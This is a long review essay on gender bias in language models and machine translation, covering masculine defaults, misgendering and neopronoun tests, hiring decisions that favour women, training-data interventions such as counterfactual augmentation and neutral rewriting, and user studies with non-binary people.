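*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The model translates both into Italian, where a female librarian is *la bibliotecaria* and a male one is *il bibliotecario*. The paper counts a pair as correct only if both translations are correct. This is much stricter than scoring sentences one at a time, because a system that always used the masculine would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

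They also wrote a third version of each sentence with "they", which gives no cue to gender, and recorded which gender the model chose.

| Model | Correct with "he" | Correct with "she" | Both correct | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 81% | 23% | 13% | 85% |
| TowerBase (2024) | 78% | 23% | 12% | 86% |
| TowerInstruct (2024) | 73% | 52% | 37% | 75% |

TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on ordinary and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase tuned on translation instructions. Llama 2 got 49% of all the sentences right, about what it would have scored by always using the masculine.

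The last column is open to the same objection as ConGA's counts, because the masculine can be neutral by Italian convention and a human translator might also choose it most of the time. The second column is harder to excuse, because no convention allows *il bibliotecario* when the sentence uses "she". Llama 2 still produced the correct feminine form less than a quarter of the time in those sentences.

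These models are small, and two date from 2024. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested larger and newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The systems translated 1,827 sentences about people's jobs from Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, into Spanish and French. All of them used masculine forms more often than feminine ones.

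Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country, where 96.5% of housekeepers are women. On average across the systems, Spanish translations made housekeepers masculine about 24 times as often as those figures would predict, or roughly 85% of the time. These scores are approximate, since the one given for cashiers would imply more than 100%. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several models consistently translated as feminine.

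The systems reflected the labour market to some extent. For GPT-5, the share of feminine translations for each occupation correlated at 0.49 with the real share of women, the highest of any system, while for Claude Sonnet 4 the correlation was 0.19. But this measures only whether feminine translations are more common for occupations with a higher share of women. A system can translate nearly everyone as a man and still have a positive correlation if its few feminine translations are mostly of nurses.

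Employment figures are also a questionable target. A system that matched them perfectly would make nearly every housekeeper a woman, a stereotype feminists have objected to for decades. The comparison is still useful because it rules out the defence that the systems only mirror the world.

Murillo and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from Spanish and English into Basque, and compared translation quality for sentences about women and sentences about men. Most differences were not statistically significant, and of the few that were, some favoured women and others men. The masculine default in these systems therefore affects the gender a translation gives people much more than it affects translation quality.

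English job titles rarely show gender, so researchers often compare the probabilities a model assigns to "him" and "her" in the same place in a sentence. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) does this with six small open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In 61% to 73% of cases on one dataset, the models' preferences matched people's judgements of which version was more stereotyped. This agreement rate measures stereotyping rather than the masculine default.

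### "People", men and abstract words

One possible source of the masculine default is the web text that models learn from. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* (2022), the psychologists Bailey, Williams and Cimpian compared word vectors computed from a very large collection of web pages. Words such as "person" and "people" were closer to words for men than to words for women. If writers used "people" equally for everyone, the word should have been about equally close to both groups of words.

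In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, Guilbeault and Desikan examined gender associations in about 100,000 English words and phrases, most of them unrelated to people. They calculated how strongly each was associated with "he" or "she" in 12 models, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for occupations. Human raters had already scored each term from 1 (abstract, like "justice") to 5 (concrete, like "rock"). In all 12 models, the more masculine terms were more abstract on average, with a mean correlation of −0.174 between masculinity and concreteness.

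A correlation of that size is small. Its square is 0.03, so knowing how masculine a term is accounts for about 3% of the variation in how concrete people find it. Another way to see this is to draw two terms at random and guess that the more masculine one is the more abstract. If both scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the guess is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.174) / π = 0.556

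or about 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. For single words alone the correlation was −0.085, and the guess would be right about 53% of the time. The tiny probability values in the paper come from the huge number of terms and don't make the effect any larger.

The 12 models include word2vec, BERT and GPT-2, and several only turn text into vectors, so most are also not what people usually mean by a language model. For evidence about chatbots, Guilbeault and Desikan used existing data in which Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral gave their first three word associations for a cue. Abstract cues drew more masculine words, with mean correlations from −0.14 to −0.22 for the models and −0.18 for human participants, so the pattern was about as strong in the models as in people.

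Their evidence from images needs more caution. A vision model classified 67% of 1.2 million faces in Google's image results as male. The correlation between a term's concreteness and its share of male faces was −0.22, but the calculation treated terms whose images had no faces as 0% male. Concrete things such as rocks are less likely to appear with people, so that choice alone produces part of the correlation. Without those terms, the correlation fell to −0.07.

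The association persisted after Guilbeault and Desikan removed gendered words and nouns for people, so dataset builders probably could not remove it by adding sentences about women surgeons. It is less clear whether they need to remove it, because nobody has shown that a weak masculine association with a verb like "justify" harms women who use chatbots, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

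### Stated pronouns

Misgendering is easier to link to a particular person. The 2023 benchmark MISGENDERED tested whether models, given a person's pronouns, could fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence. Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the test in *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), using the models available in July 2025. In a typical item, the model is told that Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and that Aamari was very stoic, then has to complete "[PRONOUN] rarely showed any emotion" with "Xe".

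The table averages the published scores within each type of pronoun. The last column gives results for prompts that included solved examples.

| Models | "He" and "she" | "They" | Eight neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original benchmark (2023) | 76% | 31% | 8% | 45–65% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92% | 99% | 98% | 99.7% |
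| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 94% | 74% | 94% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 24% | 31% | 89% |

The best models of 2025 got nearly everything right on this test. The rise from 8% to 97% exaggerates the progress, though, because the 2023 average included much weaker models than the best of that year. According to Tang and colleagues, ChatGPT already scored about 75% on the less common pronouns in March 2023.

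DeepSeek's low scores seem to have a different cause. It scored lower with "he" than with most neopronouns, though a model that writes fluent English can certainly use "he". A few examples raised its score for "he" from 21% to 78%, so it probably misinterpreted the task or the expected form of the answer. Its 31% for neopronouns, viewed alone, could be mistaken for a bias against non-binary people.

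Tang and colleagues added a reverse test, in which the model reads a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and chooses between male, female and non-binary. Names sometimes overrode pronouns. When a person with a typically female name was called "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 42% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 98% of the time. The scoring assumes that "he" means a man and "xe" a non-binary person, which is the inference from pronoun to identity that Cao and Daumé warned against. A low score still shows that the model gave the name more weight than the pronoun, but the test partly rewards guessing a person's identity, which a careful system would decline to do.

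### Pronouns in longer texts

Filling a gap right after reading a list of pronouns is easier than using them consistently in ordinary writing. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) tested 22 models in seven ways, one of which was to start a text with a pronoun and let the model continue it. Averaged over 11 sets of pronouns, Claude 4 kept to the right one 75% of the time, GPT-4o 73%, GPT-4 65% and GPT-2, from 2019, 22%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored low partly because almost half of its continuations contained no pronoun, which the test counts as a failure even though it misgenders nobody.

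The index has a larger flaw in how it turns these accuracies into a fairness score. It divides their standard deviation, σ, by their mean, μ, and calculates

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

A model that is right 90% of the time with "he", 90% with "she" and 30% with "xe" has a mean accuracy of 0.7, a standard deviation of about 0.28 and a score of 0.71. A model that is right only 10% of the time with each pronoun gets a perfect score of 1, because its accuracy doesn't vary. The accuracies for each pronoun are therefore more informative than the score.

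Changing the pronoun made little difference on another of the seven tests, which used mathematical word problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 solved 92% of the problems on average, and the leading models did nearly as well when the person in the problem was referred to as "xe" or "thon". This is good evidence against the possibility that models give worse help to people with unusual pronouns, at least for arithmetic.

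*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing everyday use. The researchers paid 100 English speakers in Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 short texts, each about a person with a given kind of name, job, title or family role. Each text referred to the person as "he", "she" or "they", or used no pronoun. April 2025 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote the texts as journalism or as comedy.

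When the original text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender. A social worker described without a pronoun became a "nice lady", and "Mrs. Thompson", referred to as "they" in the original, became "she". The additions followed stereotypes. For people in neutral roles such as "healthcare worker", the models wrote "he" more often than "she". In another text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o turned Eli into a woman.

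Singular "they" also caused errors that have little to do with stereotypes. When one text said of a neighbour, Mr. Jackson, "They seem fine", Gemini wrote about "the Jacksons". Problems like this and the assumption about Eli affected 2.2% of the data, and Kotek and colleagues left them out of their main figures.

GPT-4o did almost perfectly on Tang and colleagues' test but often added genders on ProText. The tests aren't equally difficult, but Tang and colleagues' prompt also states the person's pronouns, while a ProText passage only uses them or leaves them out. Users could therefore reduce misgendering by stating the pronouns in the prompt. That won't help the people in the text if the user doesn't know their pronouns or doesn't think to state them. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores can't be taken as estimates for the assistants of late 2026.

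### Decisions that favour women

Nearly everything so far shows men as the default. When models make decisions about people, many of them lean the other way.

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models" in October 2026. These language models give a probability for each possible answer to a question, and software then acts on the most likely one. The six were TypeSafe's Jev 1.14, Perplexity's pplx-decider, Cloudflare's clef-flash, IBM's granite-switch, Liquid AI's d1 and Jared Palmer's Kev. The main test used 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone should get a loan, a transplant or a visa. Havinga varied the person's age, race and gender and kept everything else the same.

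Five of the six models gave women a significantly better chance of a favourable answer than men, while d1 showed no significant difference. The gaps were 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A rise of 0.10 turns a 50% chance into 52.5%. Changing the person from a man to a woman altered the final answer in 1% to 3.5% of cases, mostly from "no" to "yes". Non-binary people did about as well as women or better in the same five models.

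Jev's answers sometimes changed even when Havinga sent exactly the same request twice, so individual reversals mean little for that model, though the overall direction is more reliable. The study is also limited because it used one wording of the question, stated gender outright instead of implying it through a name, and tested no system in actual use.

Havinga also asked the six models how acceptable it would be to harm a man or a woman to prevent a disaster. All six rated violence against the man as more acceptable. On a scale of 1 to 7, the ratings for harassing a man and harassing a woman to stop a nuclear apocalypse differed by 2.8 points for pplx-decider and 1.7 for Jev. People show a similar asymmetry, and Havinga acknowledges that calling it a bias is a moral position that the data cannot settle.

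The hiring studies mostly agree with the decision study. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models approved the same résumé for a man and for a woman. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest kind of model in the set, was the only one that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, by between 0.18 percentage points (Gemma 4) and 5.8 (Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The advantage for women therefore varies widely among newer models.

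*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which concerns hiring in Japan, cites earlier studies that also found bias in favour of women. In the JobFair project, seven of ten models disadvantaged men in at least one industry, and David Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. The paper also cites a contrary result and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered wording in the job description.

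Language models can favour women in hiring but disadvantage them in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models act as hiring managers. The models rated women as better qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them as otherwise identical men, but recommended paying women less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar a man would get. A company that checked only its hiring rates would see the preference for women and miss the pay gap.

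Even in English prose, language models no longer reliably default to "he". Shan and colleagues gave their 22 models sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" to continue, covering 40 occupations dominated by men and 40 dominated by women. Claude 4 wrote "she" in 72% of cases, "he" in 26% and "they" in 2%. If it had followed the stereotype for each job, it would have written "she" and "he" about equally often. No model used a neopronoun unprompted. That is a reasonable choice for an unknown friend, but the index gives full marks only to a model that uses every pronoun equally often, including neopronouns such as "thon".

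### Defaults and disadvantage

These results weaken the common argument that skewed associations lead to women losing out on jobs. Blodgett and colleagues had found that researchers mostly assumed this link, and when others measured models' decisions, it did not hold for most of the recent models tested. The mismatch is not entirely surprising, since Havinga cites studies from 2021 and 2022 which found that measures of a model's internal associations do not reliably predict bias in applications.

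Masculine defaults persist. GPT-5 mostly refers to workers as men when it translates from Basque, and a woman whose employer reads such a translation is still misdescribed. This is a representational harm whether or not another model would have approved her loan. The feminist case is stronger if it rests directly on that harm.

Some feminists would interpret the decisions favouring women as benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are good but need protection. This interpretation, which Havinga also mentions, fits the moral dilemmas quite well but fits loans and visas less well. If advantages for either gender count as sexism against women, the theory also becomes as untestable as Seaborn and colleagues' reading of "mom" in MASSIVE. A program that rejects a man because he is a man does him an allocational harm, and this is wrong for the same reason that Amazon's recruiting tool was.

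Models that favour women can still give stereotyped answers. Havinga gave the six models questions about two people with too little information to answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". Jev always chose "unknown". When the other five named someone, they chose the person who fit the stereotype in 59% to 81% of cases. The models' makers advise software to act only on confident answers. For some models, following this advice raised the stereotyped share, from 76% to 85% for granite-switch, because the stereotyped answers tended to be the confident ones.

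Nobody knows exactly why recent models favour women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the models that favoured women also tended to favour Black applicants, and suggests that tuning for good behaviour caused both. Shan and colleagues attribute the frequent "she" to developers' attempts at debiasing. Neither study tested its explanation by comparing a model before and after tuning. Havinga did compare the decision models with the models they came from, and found the moral asymmetry in both, so the decision training cannot be its only source.

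Anyone building a dataset therefore needs to define the balance they want and test for it. If a model's decisions already favour women, adding more favourable text about women as a correction would make those decisions worse. Before adding text, a developer should measure the decisions or translations that the product will make.

### Adding and swapping sentences

The tests so far show how finished models behave. Other researchers have changed the training data to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

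*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this with small models that take little compute to train from scratch. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. This made the training data about 59% larger and balanced its feminine and masculine words.

Adding sentences might change a model regardless of their content, so the researchers trained a second model with the same number of randomly chosen sentences repeated. In the model trained on the original text, bias grew steadily during training. The reversed copies prevented most of that growth, while the plain repeats reduced bias only a little. Both additions slowed the learning of some features of grammar, so the slowdown seems to come from repetition, not from gender balance. With longer training, the model with reversed copies nearly caught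 up. The results changed little when the researchers started training from different random values.

This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that changing the data changes the model. However, the models were very small, and they were tested on a bias benchmark rather than on translation or hiring decisions. Large models also go through later tuning, which may undo the improvement or make it unnecessary.

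Training a new model from scratch is too expensive for most developers of large models. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which an existing model such as BERT is trained further on balanced sentences. In one example, "the guy programmed at his computer" is paired with "the woman programmed at her computer". Swapping words this way can be awkward, because "guy" is casual and "woman" is not. A model could learn to associate casual language with men even if its pronouns stay perfectly balanced.

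*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more selective experiment, in which researchers find the training documents that mention certain professions, swap the gender of the pronouns in them and retrain the model. They can then test whether the model still does better when pronouns match the stereotype for a profession. If changing only those documents were enough, developers could leave the rest of the collection alone.

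None of this swapping answers Seaborn and colleagues' objection that it leaves out everyone who is neither "he" nor "she".

### Rewriting text in neutral language

Another approach is to remove gendered language. *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) presents a tool that rewrites English into gender-neutral forms, with fewer than two wrong words per thousand in the paper's tests. Such a tool makes it easy to rewrite large amounts of text.

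In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024), Bartl and Leavy replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, as in the title, and "he" and "she" with singular "they", then trained three existing language models further on the rewritten text. Overall, the models produced fewer stereotypes and less harmful language, including in response to prompts about LGBTQ people. How much each model improved depended on the model and on how many times it was trained on the text.

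*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) then found side effects in Bartl and Leavy's versions of GPT-2. The models had become more likely to write "they" than a gendered pronoun, even when an earlier word had made the person's gender clear. It is odd to call a woman "they" after a text has described her as someone's mother, and Kotek and colleagues point out that it may count as misgendering if she has said that her pronoun is "she".

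The follow-up also found that when the first mention of people was neutral, the most likely continuation was still masculine, the default Bartl and Leavy had hoped to remove. The model had improved on their own measure of stereotyping, so the remaining default would have gone unnoticed without a second test. Neutral text seems to have been more effective at getting the model to use a new pronoun than at changing this default.

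A mixture of pronouns would probably work better than converting every text. If some texts use "she" for women, some "he" for men, and others "they" or "xe" for people who use those pronouns, training rewards the model for learning which pronouns go with which person. This is closer to what feminists mean by plural data, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Splitting words into pieces

Even well-chosen text can lose some of its value before training, when it is split into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make tokens, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often. "Her" is so frequent that it soon becomes one token, but "xem" is rare and may remain split into "x" and "em". The model then has to learn that these two tokens together form a pronoun.

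*Tokenization Matters* (2023) claims to be the first work to link this splitting to misgendering. It found that models that misgendered people who use neopronouns often could not use those words as pronouns at all. Its remedy gives each neopronoun its own token, as "he" and "she" have. The paper also tried to use what the model had already learned about ordinary pronouns.

This affects the argument for inclusive data because the same number of sentences can teach a model less about "xem" than about "her". Splitting does not always prevent correct use, though, since GPT-4o and Claude 4 got about 97% of neopronouns right when the prompt listed them. Tang and colleagues attribute the progress since 2023 to larger models, better training data and instruction tuning, but do not separate their effects.

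### What changes without more inclusive text

Llama 2 and the two models built from it make a useful comparison because all three have the same size and structure. Training Llama 2 on additional text to produce TowerBase did not reduce its masculine default. The default fell only after instruction tuning, by about ten percentage points, and the share of correct translations with "she" more than doubled.

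Instruction tuning uses new examples, so this change did involve data. But its purpose was better translation, and Manna and colleagues could not tell which part of it helped. Accuracy with "he" fell, so part of the gain for women came with more errors for men. mBART, an older system with a different structure, still got slightly more pairs right than TowerInstruct (38.5% against 36.7%).

Manna and colleagues also measured how much weight each model gave to the pronoun "she" while it wrote the job title. In one part of the network, the weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the rise came with the extra text, but the translations improved only after the tuning, so TowerBase may have picked up the information without using it. The researchers treat this as a correlation because they did not alter the weights to test the effect.

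If that interpretation is right, a dataset builder could add good examples and see no benefit until someone tuned the model to follow the context, so a disappointing result before that tuning would not prove that the examples were useless.

Murillo and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of text matters too. Latxa is a version of Llama 3.1 that researchers adapted to Basque, using text they had not chosen to balance gender. The correlation between Spanish translations and real employment was 0.41 for the larger Latxa, compared with 0.22 for the original Llama. The local text brought the pattern across occupations closer to local reality, but the model still favoured masculine forms.

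*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) tests changes inside the model rather than to its training data. It identifies the individual units in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond most strongly to feminine, masculine or neutral wording, most of which are in the first few layers. Switching off two of the three groups steered the model towards the third when it rewrote a sentence, with less spillover into the other genders than earlier methods of this kind. Someone still has to decide which gender a sentence should have, and no change inside the model can supply that information when, for example, an email mentions a stranger called Leslie.

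## Interviews, surveys and perception experiments with users

Benchmark designers decide in advance which answers count as wrong. A benchmark can't show whether users object to those answers, or to others it accepts, so researchers have to ask them, and they seldom do. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those, participants only checked the software's output.

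### Harms that non-binary respondents named

An early exception is the survey by Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. They used social media and mailing lists to reach 19 non-binary people familiar with AI. Respondents read definitions of representational and allocational harm and tried three kinds of software. They then said whether they could think of bad outcomes for non-binary people, gave examples, and rated their severity from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives).

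| Software | Could think of a bad outcome | Average severity, representational | Average severity, allocational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 84% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Working out whom a pronoun means | 84% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Translation | 89% | 3.7 | 3.5 |

(These averages are recalculated from the published percentages, which imply that 14 to 17 people answered each severity question.)

The respondents' examples are more informative than the ratings. One respondent gave Google Translate the French for "she and her wife got married yesterday" and got back "she and his wife". This error comes from the assumption that a wife has a husband, so a list of stereotyped occupations would never catch it. Other respondents pointed out that some non-binary people choose a single letter or an ordinary noun as a name, and that software that doesn't recognise such names might discard their job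 applications.

Dev and colleagues asked respondents whether software could have undesirable outcomes for non-binary people just after showing them two definitions of harm. That order will probably lead people to think of such an outcome, although Dev and colleagues describe their questions as non-leading. The survey therefore shows what kinds of harm people foresee, but it is weak evidence of how often those harms occur. All but two respondents were white, and most were researchers, software engineers or students.

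One of their complaints was that software can't handle neopronouns. In 2021, Dev and colleagues tested this on the language model BERT by giving it sentences that contained one form of a pronoun and having it fill in another form. It chose correctly 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze". The best models of 2025 rarely fail when a prompt states the pronouns, so this complaint is now partly out of date.

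### Voices for assistants and speech devices

*Speaking from Experience* (2021), by Rincón, Keyes and Cath, interviewed trans and non-binary people about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find conventional voice AI overlooks trans and nonbinary users*, the researchers recruited 15 people through LGBTQ+ community centres and Facebook groups in two cities. They asked how assistants represented them, how developers should change the assistants, and what worried them about the technology's expanding role. Thirteen of the participants were negative about how the voices represented people, and 11 said the assistants were not designed for them.

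Participants objected to the obvious remedy, a single gender-neutral voice meant to represent everyone trans or non-binary, because it would obscure the differences among them and reinforce the idea that pitch determines gender. The researchers made a similar criticism of Q, which its developers announced in 2019 as the first non-binary voice for technology. Participants suggested a wide range of ungendered voices instead. Several also worried about privacy and doubted that companies would keep their promises, concerns that no choice of voice would resolve.

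A synthetic voice matters more to people who use it as their own. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) surveyed people who speak through communication aids with AI-generated voices. On a five-point scale, the eight non-binary respondents rated nearly everything about one point lower than the 45 men and women did. Some had settled for a child's voice as the closest to neutral. In a group of eight, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would raise the average by half a point, so the reasons people gave are better evidence than the size of the gap. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026) argues that studies of non-binary users have focused on whether a voice matches a person's gender. It examines more broadly how much control people have over their voice and what they say with it.

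### The same story about four people

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed study of reactions to a chatbot's writing, *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. They asked ChatGPT for stories about a person buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs, or simply having experiences. They also replaced "person" with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person", and ran each of the 16 prompts ten times.

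| Main character | Pronouns in the 40 stories | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Man | He | Career, unemployment, providing for a family |
| Woman | She | Independence, growth, money worries, rejection |
| Non-binary person | They | Authenticity, advocacy, misgendering |
| Person | She in 22, he in 15, none in 3 | Personal growth, studies, work |

The researchers interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men, for about 65 minutes each. They recruited most of them through university email, Slack groups and X, and found three of the non-binary participants through a commercial recruitment site. All 25 already used ChatGPT at least weekly. After each story, the interviewer asked for immediate reactions, then asked whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender and whether the text could seem offensive or harmful.

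Non-binary and transgender participants criticised the stories about non-binary people most strongly. One took the message to be "I'm non-binary, but I'm as good as a man or a woman", and called this condescending. Another was offended that the character had become "an object of struggle". A third thought the text seemed inauthentic but not necessarily offensive. Many of the women and men also noticed the emphasis on identity, and one woman remarked that non-binary people are "not a mythical creature". But two men saw no problem, and some women felt unqualified to judge.

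Women and men disagreed more about the stories with a woman as the main character. Women were uncomfortable with characters who were emotional, shy or hesitant, and non-binary participants made similar criticisms. Several men called such stories creative or even "quite perfect", though three thought the tone was stereotyped. Nobody found the stories about men offensive, although participants in all three groups noticed their stereotyped language.

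The neutral prompt divided the non-binary participants. Some liked the absence of gendered assumptions. Others objected that a "person" never turned out to be non-binary, and three were offended by the lack of diversity. The 40 stories support the factual part of this complaint, since all but three made the character "she" or "he" and none used "they". But a reader sees only one story at a time, and any story that mentions gender has to choose one. As one man pointed out, the choice is biased only if it is unequal across many stories. Detecting such an imbalance requires counting the characters' genders rather than interviewing readers.

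Correct pronouns are necessary, but a story can use the right pronoun and still present it as the most interesting thing about a person. ChatGPT used "they" for the non-binary characters, apart from some inconsistency that women noticed in a story about someone called Taylor. It would therefore have scored well on a misgendering test for the stories that non-binary participants disliked most.

Comparing model outputs can also detect the problem behind this complaint. *Unequal Voices* (2025) compared what two newer open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, wrote about queer people, people with some other stated identity, and people with no stated identity. The texts about queer people contained more about pronouns, misgendering and discrimination than those about either of the other groups. In simulated medical appointments, queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health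 or transition, while other patients discussed a broader range of health problems. The comparison with other stated identities shows that these differences didn't arise simply because the prompt mentioned an identity.

Participants in Gaba and colleagues' study suggested that ChatGPT should ask clarifying questions, give every gender equal depth, and learn from more varied data, including first-hand accounts by gender minorities. This directly supports the claim that users want inclusive data, but it is weaker evidence that such data would work, since a user can tell that a story is condescending without knowing whether the training text, later tuning or prompt wording made it so.

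The study has other limits. The first 12 participants read a different set of stories from the other 13, so some disagreements may come from the texts. The stories were generated in February 2024 with the free version of ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. Gaba and colleagues also report that men trusted ChatGPT more than women and non-binary people did. That finding is based on eight men, and the statistical model as described does not account for differences between individuals.

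### Gender in a chatbot's style

In October 2026, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri ran a much larger experiment, reported in *A Cracked Mirror* (2026). They recruited 1,060 US adults, representative by sex, age and ethnicity, through the paid survey site Prolific. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, knowing that it was an AI. For each chat, the researchers randomly assigned a topic (commuting, relationships, sports or none) and instructed the model, without giving examples, to use one of seven styles from "very masculine" to "very feminine". The participant then rated the chat partner on the same seven-point scale and explained the rating.

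| Style in the instructions (0–6) | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| 3, neither | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 1.49 |

The averages for the two extremes differ by 2.51 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations, which is a very large effect size. Neighbouring styles are much harder to tell apart. "Very" and "moderately" masculine differ by only 0.16 standard deviations.

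The "neither" style averaged 0.27 points on the masculine side of the midpoint, an effect size of about 0.2. With 737 chats in that condition, chance is unlikely to explain the lean, but it is small, and the median rating was exactly "neither". The result is consistent with a masculine default, but it doesn't show how a model sounds when nobody mentions gender, because the instructions explained the whole scale to the model. Fadaei and colleagues note the same limitation.

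Women rated the three middle styles as slightly more masculine than men did. The p-value for "neither" was 0.047, which is weak evidence when several levels are compared. Ratings also varied by topic under masculine instructions, with chats about sports seeming the most masculine and chats about relationships the least. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it showed knowledge of mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother".

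The written explanations show that recognising a style is separate from liking it. In the feminine style, models wrote "aww" and called people "sweetie", which some participants found warm and others annoying or infantilising. The shorter, more direct replies in the masculine style seemed logical to some and rude to others. Some participants also questioned their own reasoning. One woman took football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she had watched a game herself the day before.

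Only 19 participants were non-binary, genderfluid or agender, too few for Fadaei and colleagues to compare them with the others. One added the caveat that the scale ignored non-binary people. A representative sample gives a good estimate of what most Americans perceive but provides little information about the people misgendering affects most. Studies of those people have usually relied on volunteers from activist and university networks, who may hold stronger views than others.

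### A chatbot's word for "I"

A chatbot writing in Japanese has to choose a word for "I", just as a human translator does. Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) tested how people interpret that choice in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*. They paid 201 people in the Kanto and Kinki regions, recruited through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing, to watch ten short silent videos of ChatGPT answering questions about Mount Fuji and sushi and telling a story about the seaside. The chatbot used a different first-person pronoun in each video. Participants said what gender and age "the AI" seemed to have, and what sort of person came to mind.

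When ChatGPT used the Japanese first-person pronouns *boku* and *ore*, it seemed masculine to people, while *atashi* made it seem feminine. *Washi* suggested an older man, and *uchi* a young woman from the countryside. Most people found *watashi*, written in Chinese characters, ambiguous or genderless, but some found it feminine and very few found it masculine. Labelling *watashi* as neutral in a dataset would miss this feminine lean. The lean also contrasts with the slight masculine one in the American experiment, though Fujii and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's politeness may explain the difference.

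Their effect sizes look enormous. On a measure where 0.5 is large, *boku* scores 3.10 against *watashi* for gender, and *washi* scores 9.55 for age. The measure is

*w* = √(χ² / *n*)

where *n* is the number of people and χ² is the chi-square statistic, with the answers for the comparison video as the expected counts. Suppose that 2 of 200 people called the AI an older adult in the comparison video and 100 did so in the new one. That answer alone would add 98² / 2 = 4,802 to χ² and push *w* to at least 4.9. Fujii and colleagues warn that small expected counts can exaggerate differences. The direction of the main results is clear, but the sizes mean little.

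No participant identified as non-binary or transgender, although the paper opens with the pressure that schools put on trans children to use particular pronouns. Two-thirds of the participants had never used a chatbot.

In other languages, verbs can also give a chatbot a gender. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual-health chatbot that used the feminine Urdu verb *karungi* ("I will do"), although its designers had given it no gender. At least one user thought of it as gendered, while others called it a machine or a robot. Polish first-person verbs mark the speaker's gender in the past tense, but *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) notes that testing how consistently models do this in conversation would take a separate study.

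### The work of correcting a translation

People's behaviour can be better evidence of harm than their statements. Savoldi and colleagues measured the time and effort needed to correct translations. They had 74 professional translators and 14 secondary-school students correct sentences that Google Translate had translated into Italian, Spanish or German. For each sentence, one participant edited the translation to refer to a woman and another edited it to refer to a man.

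Correcting 250 translated sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes when they referred to women and 1 hour 8 minutes when they referred to men. The feminine versions also needed about three times as much editing (four times, according to the paper's summary). Even when the English sentence made the gender clear, the feminine versions took 36% longer. At one common rate based on the amount of editing, a client would pay €203 for the feminine text and €177 for the masculine. If the client paid by the word, the translator would not be paid for the extra work.

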